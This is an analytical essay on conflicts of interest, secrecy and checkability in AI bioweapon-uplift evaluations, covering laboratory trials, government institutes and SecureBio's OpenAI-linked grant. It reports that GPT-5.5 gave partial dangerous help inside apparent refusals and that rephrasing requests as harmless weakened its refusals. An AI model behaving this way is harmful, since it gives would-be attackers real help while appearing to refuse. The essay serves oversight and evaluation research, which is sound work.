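Both early studies were paper exercises. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants received no laboratory training except in safety.

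The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) managed this (p = 0.759). Based on these results, the success rate with a model could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without one.

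The other results leaned towards a small benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher among those with models. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

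Participants had particular trouble getting good advice on DNA assembly from the models, which often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their full analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Neither of the earlier reports mentions a registered plan. As in OpenAI's study, the people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one reliably. They still didn't know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favour one side.

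The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and chose the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting that gap. At the success rate they saw without models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, the plan is evidence against the trial having been designed to find nothing, because it would probably have detected the large effect its designers expected.

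Hong and colleagues confirm that the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial, which matches the one the Forum and Sentinel Bio had announced. The advisory board authorised publication. The Forum had called this board independent, but the ten members thanked in the paper include a representative of the Forum and another of Sentinel Bio. According to the paper, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

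The Forum's members include the developers of the models in the trial. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies also helped with the trial's design and operations. The models ran without the usual safety filters. The researchers declare no competing interests, which may be accurate for them as individuals, but the industry was still involved in the study in several ways, and readers have to look in the methods and acknowledgements to find them.

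### Which models the results cover

| Study | Source of money | Models | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Gifts to RAND and RAND's own income | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | Score of 3.30 with a model, 3.52 without |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, presumably | GPT-4 (mid-2023 version), and a version that didn't refuse | Accuracy up 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students |
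| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

Even the newest of these results is old for this field. Participants in the laboratory trial could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks or so, and SecureBio has since recorded much higher virology scores for later models. A higher-scoring model wouldn't necessarily have helped those participants, because their difficulties were partly practical, but the 2025 result may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2.

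A trial published in the same month found a much larger effect on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered over 17% of questions correctly, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.4, and the paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. The questions came from several benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The models didn't help on one benchmark, which asked for long written answers.

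The results of the two trials are compatible, because a novice can answer a written question by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice and notice when that advice is wrong.

### How researchers measure a funding effect

A funding effect is a statistical association between who pays for a study and what it finds or concludes. The best evidence of funding effects comes from medicine, because companies pay for many drug trials and most reports name the funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to collect trials of the same kind of treatment, divide them by whether industry funded them, and compare how often each group favours the treatment.

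Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, has combined many of these comparisons. An early version of its review covered 48 papers and found that industry-funded studies were more likely to find that a drug or device worked and to recommend it, and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017 with 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption* reports that the results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

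Cochrane expresses the size of such an effect as a risk ratio, which is the share of favourable results in one group divided by the share in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.15. The paper expresses this gap as an odds ratio of 2.9, which sounds much larger because odds ratios exaggerate differences between outcomes that are already common. Every trial in this comparison had some industry funding, so the comparison doesn't measure how industry-funded trials differ from fully independent ones.

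Even a clear funding effect doesn't prove that anyone changed a result. A company may pay for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work. It may also choose a weak treatment for comparison, or publish its successes faster than its failures.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with seven of the 11 with other funding (64%). The risk ratio is about 1.26, larger than in the most-cited drug trials. The review had too few trials without industry money to tell a real difference from chance. Researchers would need roughly 120 trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

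### What each payer might have preferred

It is much harder to tell what the funders of these AI studies wanted than it is in a drug trial, where the sponsor nearly always wants the drug to work.

OpenAI had a clear reason to prefer a small effect, since a large one could have led to regulation or delayed its products. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quotes Gizmodo's suggestion that the company wanted to "ease our concerns" because policymakers were pressuring it. But OpenAI was also setting up a programme to prepare for dangerous models, and evidence of some danger would have helped justify it.

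RAND's donors are harder to judge because the report doesn't name them. If they included Open Philanthropy, which supports work on catastrophic risks, they might have preferred a warning to the null result that RAND published. The "income from operations" gave RAND no obvious reason to prefer either result.

The laboratory trial's funders probably had different interests. The companies behind the Frontier Model Forum could use a null result to defend releasing their models, while Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, might have found an alarming result more useful. Each funder had one seat on the advisory board, so neither could control it alone. Mixed funding offers some protection, but only against pressures on which the funders disagree, and both would gain from a study showing that tests like the ones they pay for are valuable.

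A null result can also satisfy people who disagree. A developer can point out that the study found no significant difference, and a donor who fears AI can reply that the study was small, the models have improved and someone should pay for a larger one. All three research teams called for further work, and their data justified it. Calling for further work also helps researchers who need another grant, regardless of who funded the last one.

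### Do the three studies show a funding effect?

If every study with human participants reports no significant difference, the studies can't show whether results vary with the source of funding, because the results don't differ.

The sizes of the effects form a pattern that simple self-interest wouldn't predict. OpenAI, which had the strongest commercial reason to find no gain, measured one for both of its groups. RAND, whose funding statement names no developer, measured a slight loss and made the most sweeping reassuring claim. But OpenAI gave its biologists a model that didn't refuse, tested individuals instead of teams, and had many more participants. Any of these differences could explain why its results differed from RAND's, and with only one study for each kind of funder, nobody can separate them from the effect of money. The two studies also weren't fully independent, because Gryphon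 took part in both.

RAND's later work makes it even harder to predict the organization's conclusions from its funding. Two years after the red-team study, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that flawed safety tests may create a false sense of security. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, so both publications may be right about the models of their time, but RAND was still willing to publish opposite conclusions.

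Unpublished studies could distort the evidence further. In medicine, people usually worry that companies hold back trials that make a product look bad. In biosecurity, a board may have good reason to hold back an alarming result. If boards approve null results and block some alarming ones, the published studies will look too reassuring, just as they would if funding from AI companies had biased them. Registering trials in advance helps because outsiders can at least see that a study took place and ask what happened to it.

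It isn't realistic to wait for 240 comparable trials, because each one is expensive and covers models that soon go out of date. A cheaper test would give independent statisticians each study's results, without its text or its funders' names, and compare the conclusions they write with the published ones. This wouldn't detect a biased design, but it could show whether some kinds of funder are linked to conclusions that go beyond the data. A stronger but more expensive test would have two teams with different funders run the same registered trial on the same models, with equal access to versions that don't refuse requests.

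## Government laboratories, secrecy and what outsiders can check

Governments can give testers resources that few think tanks or AI companies have, such as intelligence about real attackers, secure buildings and staff with clearance to see secrets. Publicly funded testers also don't have to rely on donors or AI developers for their salaries. But outsiders may be unable to check the work.

### What governments bring to testing

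An intelligence agency may know what a terrorist group tried to buy and where its plans failed. Testers with security clearances can use those facts to build a threat model, while everyone else must rely on published cases. If secret reports showed that three groups gave up at the same laboratory step, a test of that step could reveal more about the danger than a long biology exam, but the testers couldn't publish their reason for choosing it.

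The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Government laboratories also have scientists, equipment and established procedures for research on people. Federally funded studies with human participants normally need approval from an ethics board, but privately funded ones may not need it.

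### The Los Alamos and OpenAI trial

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is best known for developing the first atomic bomb. A contractor runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Department of Energy, not the defence department.

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the first laboratory test of a model that could see and hear. Experts and novices would carry out safe, standard tasks with help from GPT-4o and could show it their equipment through a camera. Los Alamos described the plan slightly differently, as a test of experts' abilities.

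The published trial was smaller and included no experts. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a text model, and five to use only the internet. Everyone tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and participants who failed could try again.

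| Result | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Made the product, as confirmed by a laboratory test | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are far too small to show whether ChatGPT helped. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one in the first row about half the time. Once three people in the internet group had finished, the difference could not have been statistically significant even if everyone in the ChatGPT group had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. They also helped participants who got stuck, so some successes partly reflect a scientist's advice.

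Their observations are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice and found it distracting. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The text model fixed this problem, but its answers were often so detailed that they slowed people down.

The paper doesn't report how many of those early volunteers succeeded, so it leaves open the question that OpenAI raised in 2024. One innocent explanation is that the video version worked badly and a better model had come out. But a measured result for the video version would have been worth publishing, even if it embarrassed OpenAI.

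Los Alamos, a government laboratory, paid for the trial from its internal research fund and supported the lead author with a fellowship. OpenAI supplied the models and technical help, so it controlled access to the models. The paper discloses the funding and OpenAI's role.

In July 2025, five months before the paper came out, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) announced that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The paper claims only that the results are "consistent with" uplift. Readers can judge which wording is fairer because the researchers published a table with a result for every participant. The table also reveals an error in the paper's text, which reports one extra success from the internet group's second attempts, while the table shows two. The error is minor, but outsiders could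 not have found it if the trial had been classified.

### The US and UK institutes

The US centre, originally the AI Safety Institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year in public money, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

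Biology is an official part of the centre's work. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes tests for risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Under the government's AI Action Plan, the centre is to lead such evaluations with developers and with agencies that understand biological risks, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains.

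By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. NIST did not say in its announcement how many evaluations covered biology, what the tests involved or how any model performed. The government also kept the details of its agreements with the companies private.

The Associated Press reports that the centre has since stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and that Congress began asking why in August. The centre has still issued guidance with two security agencies on what developers should do when an AI agent acts without instruction during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That guidance may help developers, but the public can't learn from it what the centre found in any particular model.

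The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, which coordinates a network of public testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, and that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to reproduce the results. The members could not agree on what to share when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Biological testing raises this problem, so the network's commitment to openness offers the least guidance on the tests for which outsiders most need it. The statement covers evaluation in general and does not describe any institute's biological tests.

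### Defence agencies

No US or UK defence agency appears to have published a document describing a test that it funded to find out whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The agencies may not fund such tests, or may fund them in secret, and the lack of public documents isn't evidence for either.

Some defence programmes involve AI testing or biology but do not test whether AI models could help an attacker with biological weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a classified process for benchmarking AI models. The defence department takes part through the National Security Agency (NSA), alongside the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The process measures cyber capabilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.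 The Federation of American Scientists mentions a defence department project that combines AI and biology, but the purpose of that project is to detect biological threats.

The same executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished the rules for these reviews by early August and kept them confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

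The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Three reasons for withholding results

Testers withhold material because the government has classified it, because it is an information hazard, or because a company considers it confidential. Each reason tends to prevent outsiders from making a different check.

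| Reason | Who decides | What it usually hides | Check it blocks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government | Intelligence about attackers, and sometimes the whole test | Review of the threat model |
| Information hazard | The testers and their advisers | Questions, dangerous answers and weak points in safeguards | Review of the questions |
| Commercial confidentiality | The developer | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and contracts | Replication |

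If a threat model is classified, outsiders can't check whether the testers picked a realistic attacker. Even if a test accurately shows that an AI model failed a laboratory task, they may not know whether anyone would need to do that task to make a weapon.

When testers hold back questions as information hazards, outside scientists can't look for wrong answer keys, unfair marking or questions that a search engine could answer. Testers may still publish the threat model. RAND, for example, described the user it had in mind for its test of AI agents but withheld some of the test.

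Commercial confidentiality can stop other researchers from repeating a test even if they have all of its questions. They would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards removed, and only the developer can supply it. If the developer has replaced that version, other researchers may never be able to repeat the test.

The three reasons for secrecy also last for different lengths of time. A company usually has less need for secrecy once it has released a model. Intelligence may stay classified for decades because it could identify a source, and a dangerous method may stay dangerous indefinitely. A report that withholds details "for security reasons" should therefore state which reason applies to which part. Otherwise, a developer could cite a real biological danger to withhold a commercially awkward result, and readers would have no way to tell.

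The secret White House rules are hard to fit into any of these categories. Parts of them may describe classified tests, but the government could probably publish the standards it asks companies to meet without revealing anything about a pathogen. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the rules. The group's Tim Harper argues that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

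### Arguments for and against secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a thorough biological test produces dangerous material. Testers may remove a model's safeguards, ask it for help with an attack and record the most useful answers. Publishing that record would give attackers the answers without their having to get past the safeguards. Even a list of failed questions could show attackers which model to use and what to ask.

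Secrecy can also make tests more accurate. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a model may do well on a published question because the answer was in its training data. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the testers not to tell competitors about it, so a rule requiring full publication might leave the government with fewer models to test.

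The argument against secrecy is that everyone who sees the results may have an interest in them, including officials who have promised rapid AI development and want good news. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the US centre could alter or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. They give no example, but outsiders could not spot one if the centre published nothing.

Both arguments are right about different parts of a test. Most of the risk comes from publishing the questions, the answers and the methods for getting round safeguards. Laboratories can publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the size of the effect at much less risk. Los Alamos could publish everyone's results because it had chosen a harmless task, and government laboratories could choose such tasks more often. The case for keeping everything secret is weak unless revealing that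 the test exists would disclose something sensitive.

### Ways to check a secret test

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 roundtable suggested that testers publish their findings for public accountability and share the sensitive details with selected people. This is sensible, but a lot depends on who selects those people and what they may do if they disagree.

Reviewers with security clearances could read the whole report, including the threat model, and write a short public opinion, which is more than any other outsider can do. But the government grants their clearances, few people have both a clearance and the right scientific knowledge, and some of those few have probably worked for the agency they would be reviewing. A reviewer who finds a serious error may also be unable to explain it in public. It would help if the agency had to publish the reviewers' verdict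 unchanged, even if it were only "we do not think the evidence supports this conclusion".

Private holdout questions, which testers keep from developers and the public, make it less likely that a model has learned the answers in advance. NIST has run a testing programme with such data since July 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the US centre worked on with Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 models and published summary scores of roughly 50% in general and 67% for the best. It also reported that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

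A holdout set doesn't show whether the questions are good. Scale, which sells training data to AI developers, helped write DualChem, ran the models and announced the scores. An outside chemist could check the questions without seeing all of them. If the chemist found no faults in 60 questions chosen at random, outsiders could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 600 were faulty. The same method would work for biology.

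Publishing summary statistics is the easiest way to let outsiders check secret tests. For a trial with people, testers could publish the number in each group, how many succeeded, the uncertainty, the model version and the state of its safeguards. In the Los Alamos trial, the group with ChatGPT did better, and readers can see how little weight that result deserves once they know that three of five succeeded at first, compared with one of five in the other group. Summary statistics can't reveal a biased marking scheme, though, because the bias would already be in the numbers.

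Testers could also state whether the parts they removed would change a reader's conclusion. They might say that the redacted pages contain only questions, or that they include a result that counts against the published conclusion. This takes almost no effort and makes a misleading redaction easier to punish later. The statement is more convincing if a cleared reviewer signs it, because otherwise the testers are vouching for themselves. Testers could also give an auditor a dated, sealed copy of their plan before they begin. The auditor could later confirm that they hadn't changed the pass mark, without revealing the test.

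Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a larger change, in which government-licensed private auditors would enforce safeguards against biological misuse. The government would define the outcomes that developers must achieve, so the auditors would not be applying a standard they wrote themselves. They would still need good access to the models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that access now varies by developer and that companies often define the scope of testing. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues urged governments to decide what adequate testing should involve. Without such a decision, an auditor could correctly certify that a company had passed a test that was too easy.

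### Whether an institute with other duties is independent

The US centre doesn't need AI companies' money because Congress funds it, but it relies on those companies to volunteer their models. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, identifies this as a weakness in the government's testing. A centre that publishes a damaging result may worry that the company won't submit its next model.

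The centre also has conflicting duties. It evaluates threats to national security, and it is the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research. NIST says its agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and to help the government understand international competition in AI. The centre's security role gives it some reason to take an uncertain danger seriously, but its role in helping the industry gives it some reason to play that danger down. These pressures do not necessarily cancel out, because the balance depends on who is in charge.

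Political control is a more immediate concern. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, had warned in May that the administration might use evaluations as a political tool. Others think a closer relationship with the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, which could leave the centre with better tests but less freedom to publish the results.

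Staff also move between the centre and the companies. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for a job at Anthropic. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want competent oversight, but it would also benefit from a respected federal test that its models could pass. None of this is evidence that anyone changed an evaluation.

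The UK institute has a much larger budget, which may allow it to do better research. But it belongs to a government department that promotes the country's technology industry, and a larger budget alone doesn't protect it from a minister who dislikes the results.

Such an institute can still do trustworthy work if the law protects the people who run its tests. The most useful protections would be a fixed term for the director, a legal right to test models before release, and authority to publish summary results without approval from a minister or the White House. The US centre has had no permanent director since Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

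## Evaluators paid by the companies they test

The government institutes that test AI models don't need AI companies' money, but many private evaluators accept it. One example is SecureBio, which OpenAI paid to test a model in 2026. A few months later, a foundation with close ties to OpenAI gave SecureBio $17.2 million for different work. Jeff Kaufman, who runs the division that received the grant, has publicly answered critics.

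### How the grant came about

One of SecureBio's two divisions tests AI models. The other, Detection, looks for new pathogens by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Most surveillance looks only for pathogens on a list, so it could miss an engineered one.

According to Kaufman, the talks began in May 2025 with a call to Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman told his team, they mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making models that help attackers. Shavit introduced Kaufman to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that made the grant.

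By April 2026, discussions about a grant to SecureBio had gone well for months, but the Foundation hadn't decided. That month, SecureBio's AI division had a week to test two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI covered the cost. SecureBio published its findings, some of them critical, while the grant was still pending. SecureBio announced the grant in August.

SecureBio plans to use the grant over a year to cut the time between sampling and a usable result from 14 days to three, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities. The grant is about five times the $3.43 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for SecureBio's detection work in Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025). It is less than 2% of the $1 billion a year that the Foundation has committed to give, according to Granted AI.

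### What SecureBio published and what OpenAI repeated

Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and found that it usually recognised dangerous requests and kept to general advice. But some answers that began as refusals went on to give real help, as in the planning task described earlier. On another task, which involved designing genetic sequences, the model refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts. The scientists could also weaken some refusals by making the request sound harmless.

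OpenAI summarised the assessment in its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document it publishes with a new model. The summary includes SecureBio's main warning, that the model might help experts with sophisticated planning, but doesn't mention the refusals that contained help. OpenAI also wrote that the model had "stronger guardrails" than its predecessor, whereas SecureBio called the model's behaviour "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4.

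The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, since SecureBio could have revised its wording after OpenAI wrote the summary, or given OpenAI an early version. Either way, someone who read only the system card would have had a higher opinion of the safeguards than SecureBio did. SecureBio now says it publishes its own reports, when the results are suitable for release, so that companies can't present its findings out of context.

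### The firewall

A firewall is a separation of budgets, staff or decisions meant to keep a funder from influencing a study. SecureBio's two divisions, Detection and AI, have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables. The grant can pay only for Detection, and it doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish or say. Kaufman adds that the money is kept in its own account, that the Foundation made the spending restriction a condition of the grant, and that nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's reports before they are published.

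SecureBio needs these rules because the Foundation is so close to OpenAI. Kaufman says the Foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the two organisations have almost identical boards. If a damaging safety report reduced the company's value, the Foundation would have less to give away. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder, now leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience. OpenAI's published biological defence plan includes "building earlier warning systems", which is what Detection does. Kaufman believes the Foundation makes its own decisions. He may be right, but outsiders have no good way to check when nearly the same people sit on both boards.

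The firewall is good at preventing direct control, since nobody at the Foundation can edit a report and the AI division can't spend the grant. Indirect influence is harder to prevent. The AI division's leaders knew about the pending grant when they tested GPT-5.5, and they may not have wanted to cost their colleagues $17.2 million. A stricter firewall would have kept the negotiations secret from them, though that would be hard to manage in a small organisation.

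SecureBio could also face pressure to report alarming results. When it announced the grant, it argued for faster detection by citing its own finding that leading AI models outscore every expert it has tested. Alarming results from one division can therefore help the other raise money. Kaufman seems aware of this kind of problem, since he asked readers to point out anything SecureBio publishes that is unfairly negative or unfairly positive about OpenAI or Anthropic.

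### The critics and Kaufman's replies

The most detailed criticism came from someone who replied to Kaufman in public, arguing that evaluators' dependence on payments from AI companies was bad in itself and that disclosing it changed nothing. Kaufman had promised that if anyone used Detection's funding to pressure the AI division, he would resign if necessary. The critic thought SecureBio would just replace him with someone with fewer qualms. A multi-year grant would have been a better sign of independence, because an organisation with one year's money soon has to ask for more.

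Kaufman answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and conceded that this might have been a strategic mistake. He also said that the AI division had repeatedly encouraged him to take the grant, because its staff didn't expect it to affect their work.

The critic asked what would have happened without OpenAI's money. Kaufman estimated that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing all money linked to AI companies would have set the work back much further, because he would have had to turn down money from Anthropic's employees and probably from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Raising funds would then have been extremely hard, and Detection would have had to shrink a great deal or do less valuable work to please other funders.

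These are Kaufman's own estimates. They explain why someone who cares about pandemics would take the grant, but they also support the critic's view that AI money has become difficult for a biosecurity organisation to avoid. The six-month figure suggests that SecureBio had a choice about OpenAI in particular, and that some people would have accepted the consequences of refusing.

Another objection was that the grant might encourage OpenAI to take more risks with biology, since it could point to better defences. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless, but argued that commercial pressure was already pushing it to move as fast as it could, so one grant would make little difference. He worried more that the company would cite the Foundation's grant as proof of its responsibility and face less pressure from politicians and the public as a result. His argument about commercial pressure doesn't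 address that worry, because it concerns only OpenAI's own behaviour.

### Access as a stronger pressure than money

Kaufman replied that he worries far less about money than about AI companies choosing who may test their models and under what conditions. An evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay it. Kaufman works outside the AI division, but his impression is that companies often allow very little time for testing or provide only a version with its safeguards on.

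Kaufman's division benefits if people think money matters less, so his ranking deserves some caution. METR is a better test because it has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. Even so, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

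OpenAI still had a good deal of power over METR's work. When METR (2026) evaluated how well GPT-5.6 Sol could act on its own, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that these staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

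By contrast, SecureBio says that AI developers have no authority to hide unfavourable findings in its reports. Formally, then, OpenAI, which did not pay METR, had more control over what METR could publish than SecureBio's policy allows a paying client. This supports Kaufman's view, although a company could still decline to work with SecureBio again.

Free access to a company's models can also resemble payment. METR uses large amounts of computing for free by running AI companies' models without charge. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, including free access for research unconnected with any particular evaluation.

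*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure across the field. Companies take part in outside testing voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, takes this arrangement for granted. It writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves developers to judge when and how much testing is useful.

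Evaluators have some power too, because a company that dropped its only outside biology tester would have to explain why. The newsletter *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described SecureBio's tests as the only independent results available for that model, apart from an inconclusive evaluation by METR.

### What the GPT-5.5 episode shows

Kaufman regards the GPT-5.5 report as the best evidence that the grant didn't affect SecureBio's testing. The AI division's leaders published criticism even though they knew the Foundation was about to decide. This is good evidence against the crudest form of influence, in which an evaluator buries bad news to protect a grant.

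A published awkward finding is good evidence that an evaluator isn't corrupt, but weak evidence that it isn't slightly lenient. Suppose an evaluator under no pressure publishes 90% of its awkward findings, a slightly lenient one 80%, and a corrupt one 10%. Someone who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be unpressured or corrupt should become 90% confident that it is unpressured after seeing it publish one awkward finding. But if the choice is between unpressured and slightly lenient, the same finding should raise their confidence only from 50% to about 53%. Researchers would need roughly 200 awkward findings from each kind of evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 80%, and nobody has close to that many.

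Leniency could also affect wording and emphasis, where it would be even harder to detect. SecureBio wrote in its GPT-5.5 report that refusals "sometimes still contained partial task solutions", but left this out of the summary at the start. Looking back in August, Kaufman called the safeguards on these tests illusory. SecureBio may have been gentle in its report, or Kaufman may have simplified a complicated result to make his point. SecureBio might also have chosen the same words if the Foundation didn't exist.

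Before it announced the grant, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. After the grant, it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and found the refusal problem described earlier. The later finding is more informative about the effect of funding, because by then SecureBio had a funder it might want to ask for a second grant.

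SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments and not for others, so it could allow a stronger test of whether payment affects its reports. Outside scientists could read the raw results with the companies' names removed, write their own summaries, and compare them with what SecureBio published. If SecureBio's versions were milder mainly for companies that paid, that would be a warning sign, though not proof, since the companies that pay may differ from those that don't. The comparison would also miss any bias in the choice of tests.

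### Payment at cost

SecureBio's policy allows a company to cover the cost of an assessment, but the payment can never depend on the result. An evaluator on these terms earns no profit from a client and no bonus for a favorable result, but it still has to pay salaries. Suppose it has ten employees and one client's payments support three of them. If that client leaves, the evaluator has to find other money for those three people or let them go, and it has no past profits to draw on.

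Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges a market price but refuses grants and investments from organisations it tests. A higher price makes each client more valuable to an evaluator, but also lets the evaluator build up savings that make losing a client easier to withstand.

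Apollo's refusal of other money matters more for the SecureBio case. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as a warning. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The Foundation's grant resembles the consulting fees more than the audit fees, because it is a large sum for separate work. Unlike the consulting fees, it buys nothing for OpenAI, and SecureBio has a firewall. A rule like Apollo's would have stopped the grant only if it treated a company and its foundation as a single organisation.

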